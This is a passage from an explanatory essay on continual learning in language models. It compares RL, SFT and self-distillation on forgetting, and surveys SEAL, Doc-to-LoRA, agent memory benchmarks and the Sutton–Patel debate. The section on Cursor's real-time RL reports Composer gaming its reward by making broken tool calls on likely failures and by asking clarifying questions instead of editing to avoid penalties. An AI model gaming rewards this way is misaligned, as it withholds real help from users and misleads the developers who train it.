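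The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the trained one, $x$ is a question from the new task, and the sum runs over all possible answers $y$. The divergence is zero if the models agree, and it grows as the trained model gives less probability to answers that the original often gave.

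Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. Under GRPO, every attempt earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and nothing changes. The divergence stays at 0. If the model instead copies demonstrators who give A 20% of the time and B 80%, the divergence rises to

$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 0.83$$

Both models are always right, but SFT has changed the policy a great deal for no gain in accuracy.

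Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to label handwritten digits, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. The network had also learned to recognise pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of that it forgot. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34–58%. For language models, the divergence explained 71%.

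They then worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence, and trained a network on those labels by imitation. This network forgot less than the one trained by RL.

The theory behind the paper's title is that RL tends to find the nearest policy that succeeds. Say the original model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10%, and wrong answers 50%. If it keeps only its correct answers, it gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the closest always-correct policy to the original, measured by the divergence in the opposite direction, $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. That divergence is 0.69 for this policy and 2.30 for one that always gives B. They also prove that RL arrives at the nearest successful policy, under simplifying assumptions that real language models do not strictly meet. The proofs use a slightly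 different distance from the one that best predicted forgetting, though in the digit experiment the two distances predicted forgetting almost equally well.

### A teacher with the demonstration in view

RL needs a reward, but for many skills a developer has only demonstrations. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a way to learn from demonstrations while training on the model's own outputs.

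The method uses the model in two roles. The student receives only the question $x$. The teacher also receives a demonstration $c$ for that question, with an instruction to write an answer of its own. At position $t$ of an answer, let $p_t(v)$ be the student's probability for token $v$ and $q_t(v)$ the teacher's. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \sum_v q_t(v)\,\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}\right]$$

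The expectation is over answers $y$ that the student writes. Both models then predict each token of $y$ from the tokens before it. The paper derives the method with $p$ and $q$ swapped, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that the version shown here worked better in practice.

In one training step, a user might ask for tomorrow's weather in Paris, and the demonstration calls a tool named "forecast". The student, which doesn't have the demonstration in its input, starts writing a tool call. At the tool's name, it gives "forecast" a probability of 30% and "current" 70%, and writes "current". The software then runs the teacher over the student's answer. With the demonstration in its input, the teacher gives "forecast" 95% and "current" 5% at the same position. The divergence there is about 0.96, and the update pushes the student's 30% towards 95%. The software makes the same comparison at every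 other position, including those after the mistake.

At the end of the step, the teacher's weights $\phi$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$:

$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\phi$$

where $\alpha$ is between 1% and 5%. This lag turned out to matter. With a teacher that never changed, the student learned less, and with no lag at all, small random changes fed back on themselves until training broke down.

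### Results on one skill and on three

The main experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters, which averaged 65.5 on the general tests before training.

| New skill | New-skill score before | After SFT | General tests after SFT | After SDFT | General tests after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
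| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

The model learned each skill better with SDFT than with SFT, and lost at most one point on the general tests. SFT's losses were uneven. After chemistry training, the score for following instructions fell from 74 to 35, while the general knowledge score fell only from 72 to 65. Some of the forgetting may therefore be a change in how the model responds rather than a loss of knowledge.

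Shenfeld and colleagues then taught one model all three skills in turn. With SDFT, the model kept each skill while learning the next, but with SFT, each skill declined once training moved on. The experiment tests retention more than cumulative learning, because tool use does not build on chemistry.

The method works only if the model can make good use of a demonstration in its context. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with SFT. The 7-billion-parameter model did four points better with SDFT, and a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better.

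SDFT can also teach a model new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had not seen. After SDFT, the model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT on the same questions and answers. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed aid that year, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after SFT. After ordinary next-token training on the articles, it scored only 9% on the direct questions. The teacher in SDFT saw the article and the correct answer. When the teacher saw only the article, the student's score fell from 89% to 75%.

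To find out whether the gains came from the teacher alone, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students on answers that the teacher had written. On tool use, these students did better than with SFT but worse than with SDFT, so it helped to train on the student's own answers. SDFT takes more computation than SFT because the student must write an answer for every example. The researchers estimate that it takes about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long.

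### Is this imitation?

Each update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, so minimising the SDFT loss is equivalent to minimising $-\sum_v q_t(v)\log p_t(v)$ at each position. This is the average imitation loss with the teacher as demonstrator, so the student copies the teacher just as AlphaZero's policy copies its own search. As in DAgger, the teacher provides targets for the situations the student produces.

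Shenfeld and colleagues also derive the method as a form of RL. They start from a learner that maximises a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times its divergence from its current policy $\pi_k$. The best policy for that goal is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x)\,e^{r(y,x)/\beta}$$

Solving for $r$ gives the reward that would make any chosen $\pi^*$ the best policy. If the model with the demonstration in its input behaves like $\pi^*$, then, up to constants that don't affect the result, the reward is

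$$r(y,x,c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

In the weather example, this reward is $\log(0.95/0.3) \approx 1.15$ for "forecast" and $\log(0.05/0.7) \approx -2.64$ for "current".

They support the assumption with two measurements on tool use. The model chose the right call 42% of the time by itself and 100% of the time with the demonstration, though the perfect score is less impressive because the demonstration contains the right call. With the demonstration, the model also stayed closer to the original model than an SFT-trained model did, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

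The derivation is correct, but it would turn almost any imitation target into a reward. Suppose a learner at the fork in the corridor goes left half the time and copies an expert who goes left 70% of the time. The implied reward is $\log(0.7/0.5) \approx 0.34$ for left and $\log(0.3/0.5) \approx -0.51$ for right. With $\beta = 1$, a learner that maximises this reward minus the penalty ends up going left 70% of the time, as it would under imitation. Calling this log-ratio a reward adds no information about which branch leads to a better outcome. If the weather demonstration had named the wrong tool, the implied reward would be higher for that tool.

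SDFT is therefore on-policy imitation. A model trained with it can apply a demonstrated skill to new questions, but someone must demonstrate each new skill. Sutton's objection still applies, because nothing in the loss depends on whether an action worked.

### Where self-distillation breaks down

A student can copy habits that make sense only for its teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues saw students begin answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when they had received no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed most of these phrases. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) found a worse version of the problem in which a reasoning model trained on medical answers sometimes cited a "reference solution" that did not exist. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that self-distillation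 can also make a model express less uncertainty while it reasons. A teacher has little to be uncertain about when its input includes the answer, but a student without the answer may need to recognize where it is uncertain and check those steps.

Long reasoning also weakened the protection against forgetting. Chavan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on worked solutions in science, finance, pathology or medicine. SFT lowered its average on general tests by 26 to 57 points, and SDFT lowered it by 15 to 25. When they used SDFT to teach the model finance and then science, its finance score fell by 20 points.

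Their own remedy, subspace tuning, restricts how the weights can change. Each weight matrix acts on its input along many directions, some much more strongly than others. The method identifies the strongest 99% and removes any part of an update that would alter them. SFT with this restriction lost at most four points on the general tests, though it used the same demonstrations and loss. In science, the model also improved from 60% to 80% on the new task. The other subjects are weaker evidence because there was little to learn. In medicine and pathology, the restricted model ended slightly below its starting score. A looser version that recalculates the protected directions every ten steps learned more in those subjects but lost about nine points on the general tests.

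### The objective, the data or the size of the steps

RL and SFT differ in several ways, so the gap in forgetting could have several causes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes SFT and RL as minimising KL divergence in opposite directions. SFT penalises a model for giving low probability to anything the demonstrator does, while RL lets it concentrate on a few successful answers. This difference in direction cannot be the main cause, because the version of SDFT that worked best uses the same direction as SFT at each token, yet it caused much less forgetting than SFT in the original experiments.

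*RL's Razor* contains a more direct test, which separates the source of the answers from the use of failures. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from an outside source | SFT | SimPO |
| The model's own latest answers | Copying successes | GRPO |

Copying successes caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, and SimPO caused about as much as SFT. Forgetting therefore depended on the source of the answers rather than on whether training lowered the probability of wrong ones. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that imitation caused less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Training only on answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting. This fits poorly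 with the explanation by distance, because the initial model's correct answers should be the nearest successful target.

The answers do not have to come from the model being trained, however. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a model by SFT on outputs from an RL-trained model, and it matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. Those outputs were fixed and came from another model, but they were close to what the original model would have written. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this closeness could matter. It proves, for an idealised model of reasoning, that SFT removes old correct solutions that conflict with the new demonstrations and keeps the rest.

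A test from November 2026 challenges the importance of the source. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated several of these comparisons with different learning rates, which set the size of each weight update, and different batch sizes, which set how many examples each update averages over. The original SDFT comparison had chosen settings by performance on the new skill alone. On tool use, that choice can be costly:

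| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.2 | 65.0 |
| SFT | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
| SFT | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| SDFT | 0.00001 | 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 |

With the gentler settings, SFT scored one point lower on the new skill but nine points higher on the general tests. When a model was trained on chemistry and then tool use, changing only the settings for the second stage let SFT retain chemistry about as well as SDFT did.

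Joshi and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which SFT had caused severe forgetting. With settings like the original ones, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 33 points on its earlier abilities. With gentler settings, it lost nothing and learned the new task as well as it did with GRPO.

Some differences remained. On bar-exam questions, SFT with its best settings gained 23 points and lost 10, while SDFT gained 27 and lost 5. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. A 1-billion-parameter model learned more with GRPO than with SFT on one task and lost almost nothing, while SFT lost three points even with gentle settings. *RL's Razor* had also tried dozens of settings and still found a gap, though with a smaller model than the one in the tool-use table.

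The source of the data thus explains the difference between RL and SFT better than the objective does, but training on data the model didn't generate doesn't have to cause severe forgetting. Forgetting seems to depend on how much training changes the network and in which directions. On-policy data limits these changes automatically in GRPO, because the updates from a question stop once all the attempts at it succeed. SFT on answers from another source keeps changing the model's wording even after the model answers correctly, so the developer has to limit forgetting by choosing gentle training settings or restricting the updates.

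Distance on the new task is probably not the complete explanation either. Chavan and colleagues added a penalty to SFT for diverging from the original model. A weak penalty did not prevent forgetting, and a strong one kept the model from learning the new task but still did not preserve its old abilities.

### Demonstrations only after eight failures

RL has its own weakness in a series of skills, because a model that never succeeds at a new task gets no signal from GRPO. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TSRL*, use demonstrations only in those cases. Their method, trigger-based supervised RL, makes eight attempts at each task and trains on them with RL. If all eight fail, it adds the imitation loss on an expert's action $a_E$ in that situation $s$:

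$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda(t)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{all eight fail}]\,\big(-\log \pi_\theta(a_E \mid s)\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when all eight attempts fail and 0 otherwise, and the weight $\lambda(t)$ falls to zero during training. If the model succeeds on 5% of attempts, all eight fail about 66% of the time. At a 50% success rate, all eight fail about 0.4% of the time, so training uses the demonstrations less and less as the model improves.

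Fu and colleagues tested this by training one model in three simulated environments, first on household tasks in ALFWorld, then on online shopping in WebShop, and then on school science tasks in ScienceWorld. The table gives the model's scores before and after the third stage.

| Training on the third task | ScienceWorld (new) | WebShop (earlier) | ALFWorld (earlier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8.5 | 70.0 | 74.2 |
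| SFT | 25.2 | 65.4 | 69.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 31.8 | 65.7 | 68.6 |
| GRPO | 29.3 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| GRPO with triggered demonstrations | 31.9 | 68.3 | 71.5 |

The triggered version learned the new task as well as SFT followed by GRPO, and retained the old ones almost as well as GRPO alone. The differences were only a few points, and gentler settings might have narrowed them. When Fu and colleagues used demonstrations more often, by also triggering them after partial success, performance on ALFWorld and WebShop fell. Keeping the weight on imitation fixed throughout training was worse still, and at full weight it reduced ALFWorld success from 80.9% to 63.5%.

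## Language models that update themselves during use

In the experiments on series of skills, researchers chose what each model learned and when. A model that learned on the job would have to make those choices itself. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel suggests that it could do so by calling its own fine-tuning as a tool. An outer loop of RL would reward the model for solving problems too large for its context, and so for teaching itself what those problems required.

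Next-token training on the text the model reads during a task would provide information that a single reward at the end does not. But Patel has heard from researchers that the simplest version, training on every token the model observes, works badly, so something has to select or rewrite the material first.

### A model that writes its own training text

SEAL, a method introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), comes close to this proposal. In the inner of its two loops, the model reads a passage and lists its implications. The software then fine-tunes the model on the passage and the list with the ordinary imitation loss, and tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again.

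The outer loop improves the lists. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five lists, and the software trains separate copies of the model on each one. It keeps the list whose copies answered best, then trains the original model to write lists like the 50 winners. Suppose a passage describes the opening of a dam. A copy that trains on a loose paraphrase might answer two of five questions, while a copy that trains on separate statements of the date, the river and the cost answers four. The outer loop would keep the second list. Its loss is

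$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j} r_{ij}\,\log \pi_\theta(e_{ij} \mid c_i)$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the $j$-th list for passage $c_i$, and $r_{ij}$ is 1 for the best list and 0 for the others. Both loops therefore apply the imitation loss to the model's own writing, and the reward acts as the filter that picks which lists to copy. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO, but found the training unstable.

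The table shows how many questions a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly without the passage, after two rounds of the outer loop. The last column gives the results when the model learned 200 passages in a single training run.

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's lists, before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
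| The passage and GPT-4.1's lists | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's lists, after RL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Adding lists written by the model itself helped by 6 points with single passages and 9 points with 200, although the lists contained little that wasn't already in the passage. RL added another 7 points with single passages but only 3 with 200.

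The wording of the instruction mattered as much as RL did. When told to rewrite the passage in several ways, the model scored 49.4% before any RL, above the 47.0% in the table. Two rounds of RL raised this to 55.6%. Across the five instructions that Zweiger and colleagues tried, RL added 2.5 to 11.4 points.

Scoring a list requires training on it, so each round took 750 fine-tuning runs and about six hours on two data-centre processors. The reward also needs questions with known answers, which came with the passages. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in its context.

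In a test of retention, SEAL updated a model's weights after each of eight passages, presented in turn. The model's scores on earlier passages gradually declined. SEAL's training did not discourage this, because the reward depended only on questions about the newest passage.

SEAL gets no reward after the RL stage. The model writes a list for each new passage and trains on it, whether or not the list helps. What it retains therefore depends on how RL trained it to write lists and on which passages a person picks. Patel's version would go further by letting the model decide when to train. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, notes that a model could in principle write any program for changing itself. In practice, both projects let the model choose only the training data and settings such as the learning rate, while people choose the update rule.

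### Training for a single puzzle

Test-time training changes a model's weights for one input and then discards the change. Zweiger and colleagues used it on ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They made extra examples by rotating, flipping and resizing the given pairs, fine-tuned the model on them with the imitation loss, and then had it solve the puzzle. The model is in effect imitating the puzzle's designer, who supplied the correct output grids.

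Ekin Akyürek and colleagues had earlier chosen good transformations and training settings by hand. SEAL's outer loop used RL to teach a model to choose them, rewarding choices that led to the right answer. A 1-billion-parameter model solved none of eight test puzzles when it only had the examples in its context. With test-time training and settings it chose itself, it succeeded in 20% of attempts before RL and 72.5% after. Test-time training with the hand-designed settings succeeded every time, but Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that test-time training could solve. Those settings were also the same for every puzzle, so RL may have taught the model one good configuration rather than how to choose settings to suit each puzzle.

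These results show that changing the weights can help a small model where examples in the context do not, and that the update needs no reward. But the model starts the next puzzle with its old weights. Dynamic evaluation, the older technique of training on each piece of text as it arrives, carries its changes forward. Both methods train on whatever input they receive, with no way of identifying which parts are worth learning.

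### Turning a document into weight changes

Fine-tuning a model on every new document is slow. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to write the weight changes directly. They started from self-distillation with a document in the teacher's context. Normally this means generating questions about each document and training on the teacher's answers. The hypernetwork $H_\phi$ instead reads the document $c$ once and outputs the changes. Its own training minimises

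$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ is an answer, $D$ is the KL divergence, and the average covers a large collection of documents and questions. The model's original weights $\theta$ stay frozen, and only the hypernetwork's weights $\phi$ change.

The changes take the form of a LoRA adapter, which replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + \alpha BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix, a rank-8 adapter needs 32,000 numbers instead of 4 million. The table compares methods on 100 reading-comprehension questions. A score of 100% means that the model did as well as it does with the passage in its context.

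| Method | Score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 87% | 0.09 seconds |
| Self-distillation on 20 generated questions | 51% | 2 minutes |
| Self-distillation on 100 generated questions | 65% | 11 minutes |
| Self-distillation on the test question itself | 99% | 9 seconds |

The last method requires the question in advance, so it is only an upper limit. Doc-to-LoRA did better than ordinary self-distillation, probably because its hypernetwork had already been trained on a huge number of documents.

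*Internalizer* (2026) describes a similar hypernetwork for a model with 284 billion parameters. With an adapter and no document in its context, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents, about 22 points more than without the adapter. In this test, the model receives the correct text before each token, so the result shows that it remembers wording but is weaker evidence that it can use the content.

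Doc-to-LoRA uses the questions in its training data to learn what to preserve from a document. It cannot reject a document that is false or useless, so the user has to decide which documents to give it. The method splits a long document into chunks, makes an adapter for each and joins them, so the combined adapter grows with the amount of text. In a test where the model had to recall one number from a long document, accuracy was nearly perfect up to about 40 chunks and then began to fall.

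When a commenter on Byrnes's essay cited Doc-to-LoRA as progress in continual learning, Byrnes replied that it was a cool idea but not what he meant by "real" continual learning. Another commenter wondered whether much larger adapters, perhaps as large as the model itself, could hold new fields of knowledge. But the training target limits the adapter more fundamentally than its size does. The student learns to match a teacher that reads the document with its original weights, so if the teacher can't understand a linear algebra textbook, the adapter won't contain that understanding either.

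A system might avoid this by reading the book in order, with the teacher using the adapter from the first chapter when it reads the second. The teacher would then understand more with each chapter. Doc-to-LoRA processes every chunk independently with the frozen model, so its results don't show whether this would work.

### Rewards from users

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the programming-tool company Cursor uses RL to keep updating the weights of its coding model, Composer, while people are using it. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, a training run adjusts all the weights, and Cursor releases the new version if it passes tests for lost abilities. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions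 a day. The short cycle also keeps the data nearly on-policy.

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Simulating a computer is easy, but simulating the person who instructs the model is hard, and learning from real sessions avoids having to do it. Cursor compared versions of its Composer model on live users' real work and measured small gains. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

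Cursor had to correct the reward as problems appeared. It originally discarded sessions in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Training therefore discouraged failed attempts but not broken tool calls, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Composer could also avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. The share of sessions with edits dropped sharply until Cursor's engineers noticed and changed the reward. Composer learns from users' reactions only as the engineers have chosen to score them.

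Of the systems that change their weights, Composer comes closest to continual learning in everyday use, and its objective is reward rather than imitation. However, it mostly learns general habits. User feedback is noisy, so Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make progress, and a lesson from one person's project would barely affect the batch average. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which might learn more specific things. Longer tasks would make feedback rarer, but a user's verdict on a finished job is clearer than their reaction to a single edit.

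### Agents that keep notes

Other agents store notes or past conversations instead of updating their weights. Byrnes thinks this cannot replace learning, because no system of scratchpads would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the twenty years in between. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how much agents gain from their stored experience.

*Continual Learning Bench* gives an agent a series of problems with a hidden pattern in common. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table and column names, and its score depends on how few queries it needs. An agent that remembers what the names mean can save queries on later questions. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some of what the agent knows becomes wrong. The benchmark compares each agent's average reward with and without its earlier experience:

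$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{experience}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

Over six kinds of task, the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the entire history in its context, achieved about 25% of the possible improvement from experience. An agent would achieve 25% if, for example, it averaged 0.40 when it started each problem afresh and 0.55 with its experience, out of a maximum of 1.

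| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with a notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

The margins of error range from 3 to 9 points, so the difference for Gemini may be chance. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with the full history. Dedicated memory software did no better. One system that retrieves stored memories matched the full history with GPT-5.4, and another that maintains a playbook gained only 8.6% and cost the most. Agents often kept their early conclusions after later feedback contradicted them. Each series had only tens of problems, and the benchmark did not test any method that changes weights.

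In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3, on series of small machine-learning research problems. Each agent had 30 minutes per problem, and either kept its files and conversation from earlier problems or started without them. The main measure was the agent's best score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. If two agents each go from 0 to 0.8 and then stop improving, one that does so after 5 minutes gets 0.67 and one that does so after 20 minutes gets 0.27, although their final solutions are equally good.

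Experience helped all five agents by this measure, by 21.3 points for Kimi K3, 7.5 for Opus 5 and 6.1 for GPT-5.6-Sol. But the experienced agents' average lead shrank from 24 points after a quarter of the time to about one point at the end. The final solutions of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were almost exactly as good without experience. Experience may have had little to add on these problems, since a fresh agent could catch up within half an hour. When Qin and colleagues gave agents only the written lessons from earlier problems, the lessons changed how the agents started but did not reliably improve their final solutions.

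Other tests show that memory usually helps, but not always. In *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 linked tasks in each of five fields, working through the tasks in order generally improved performance, though the size of the improvement varied widely between models. *SCLATE* (2026) found that every form of memory beat having none across ten models, but that agents did worse with an added memory system than with their built-in memory in 11 of 50 comparisons. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, stress that a continual learner must also avoid interference from irrelevant experience.

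*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) studies an agent that stores everything it knows in a folder of notes and scripts while it plays unfamiliar games. New levels begin without warning, and outdated notes from earlier levels sometimes made the agent play worse.

In most of these systems, the model decides what to write down, and nothing checks whether the note is useful. By contrast, the code-repair agent in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* keeps a skill only if the skill passes tests on running code, and later retrieves it only for the same family of tasks. This raised average performance by 0.055, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an agent that never updated its memory. An agent that shared one memory across all tasks did slightly worse than the agent that never updated, so retrieving skills only for relevant tasks was as important as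 storing good ones.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that combining notes, retrieval and distillation into the weights might be enough. The main obstacle may be practical, since updating a large model often or separately for each user is expensive. But the essay also takes seriously the possibility that something more basic is missing. Animals have overlapping learning processes that last from milliseconds to a lifetime, while language models have a sharp boundary between learning in context and learning in the weights.

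### Can a closed group of models invent new concepts?

In the comments on his essay, Byrnes goes further. He believes that open-ended self-distillation will fail because a closed system of language models cannot come up with useful new concepts and train them into its own weights. A commenter asked why not, and pointed to a newly published system that had made progress in mathematics in a way that seemed to resemble human research, though the commenter granted that it had probably not invented any new concepts. Byrnes left the question open, but he thought it important that the system relied on the proof checker Lean to determine which proofs were valid, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without proof checkers.

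Lean supplies information from outside the models, so a system that depends on it isn't closed in Byrnes's sense. The comparison with human history is less decisive, because mathematicians without computers could still check one another's arguments and test conjectures on examples. Language models can do both too, so the question is whether they judge well enough to stop errors from building up.

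Random misjudgements need not prevent improvement, as the example of the imperfect filter at the fork in the corridor showed. Blind spots that the models share are more dangerous. If the models accept 90% of sound arguments and also 90% of arguments with a particular flaw, training on the accepted arguments leaves the proportion of flawed ones unchanged.

A proof checker also does not measure whether a new definition is useful, but a reward like SEAL's could. The software could train one copy of a model on the definition and its explanation, leave another copy unchanged, and keep the definition if the trained copy then proved more new theorems than the other. Such a system would train concepts into its own weights and select them by their usefulness, though it would still need Lean to check the theorems. The mathematical results of 2026 show that models can find new proofs, but they don't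 show that this procedure would work. To test Byrnes's full claim, an experimenter would have to remove Lean as well and see whether the models could keep improving using only their own judgement.

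## Agents that learn only from their own experience

Language models working by themselves may be unable to judge their own ideas, but an agent that acts in the world can observe the results of its actions. Sutton and his former student David Silver, a leader of the AlphaGo project, build their case on this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They accept that copying people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. They doubt that copying alone can go further in many important fields, because new theorems and technologies are not in human records, and the records that could still improve a strong model are running out.

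The proposed agent would learn from one unbroken stream of actions and observations. The stream could last for years, so the agent could accept a worse result today for a better one next year. It would run code or operate laboratory equipment as well as talk to people, and learn a model of what its actions do.

Silver and Sutton emphasize where rewards come from. An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it is guessing at the outcome, and a model trained on such scores can't discover that an odd-looking recipe is delicious. Someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted provides what they call a grounded reward, because the report measures a consequence of following the recipe. People can therefore supply grounded rewards, as long as they judge results.

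Grounded rewards can still be bad ones. Cursor scores Composer by how users react to its work, and Composer still learned to avoid penalties without helping anyone. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that itself learns from users. If a user wants to get fitter, a network might combine their heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, then change how it combines them when the user complains. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

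Silver and Sutton's leading example of learning from experience began with human data. AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program, first trained on about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton also define reinforcement learning broadly enough to include adapting to feedback in context, without changing weights. Sutton is stricter in his interview with Patel, where he says a continual learner should store what it learns in its weights.

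### What discovery requires

In a 2026 talk, Sutton described discovery as a process in which a system produces different options, tests them, and keeps what works. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that Sutton sees the same process in evolution, planning and RL. Ordinary generative models produce plenty of variation but do not evaluate it, so they lose good new ideas as soon as they produce them.

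The models that proposed new materials show what he means, since nothing in the imitation loss identified which of their proposals were true.

Sutton exempts some systems built on language models from this criticism. He counts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as capable of true discovery, along with AlphaProof and AlphaZero, because code can be tested. The mathematical results of 2026 don't contradict his view, since the models had proof checkers to test their work. His list also includes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but it fits this standard less well. It learned mainly from structures that people had measured, and although it estimates its confidence in each prediction, it doesn't test the prediction on a real protein.

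Retention can also mean either saving a result or changing the model that produced it. Claude Code keeps a working program by saving it to a file, but the model's weights stay the same. A system can therefore make discoveries without getting better at making them, whereas Sutton wants it to do both.

### Imitation as a starting point

Patel accepts that future systems will learn mostly from experience, and asks why they can't start from a language model. Sutton answers that prior knowledge has to be knowledge about something. A language model's training doesn't define a right action, so in his view there is no truth for the model's knowledge to be a first guess at.

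This seems too strict, because the definition can come later. Suppose a learner must pass 20 forks like the one in the corridor and gets a reward only if it goes left at all of them. A learner that starts by choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts ($2^{20}$). One that first copies people who go left 70% of the time succeeds about once in 1,250 ($1/0.7^{20}$), even if those people knew nothing about the reward.

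Copying people's habits can also make success less likely. If the same people went left only 1% of the time at one of the forks, the copy would succeed about once in 88,000 attempts, which is still better than choosing at random. If they never went left there, a perfect copy would never succeed.

Sutton objects to starting from human knowledge because of how it has turned out in the past, though he does not think it has to be harmful. Researchers who started that way became attached to it, and methods that relied on search and learning overtook theirs, as he argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel borrows a comparison between human knowledge and fossil fuels, which will run out but which people needed before they could build solar panels. He expects that if language models reach general intelligence first, the systems they build next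 will follow Sutton's vision.

The two sides had moved closer by 2026. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton says prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed, who founded a company with Sutton, says developers can do as much pretraining as they like, but he objects to stopping there.

### One-token episodes

Patel describes imitation as RL with one-token episodes, and whether this is right depends on the reward. It is exactly right if the reward is the log probability that the model gave the recorded token, because the expected reward is then the imitation loss with its sign reversed. But that reward depends on the model's whole list of probabilities, while an RL agent normally picks one action and gets a reward for that action.

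Suppose instead that the learner picks a turn at the fork and earns a point if it matches the record. If the demonstrator goes left 70% of the time and the learner does so with probability $p$, the expected score is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. This learner always does what the demonstrator did most often. The table shows how often each learner ends up going left, when only the left branch pays.

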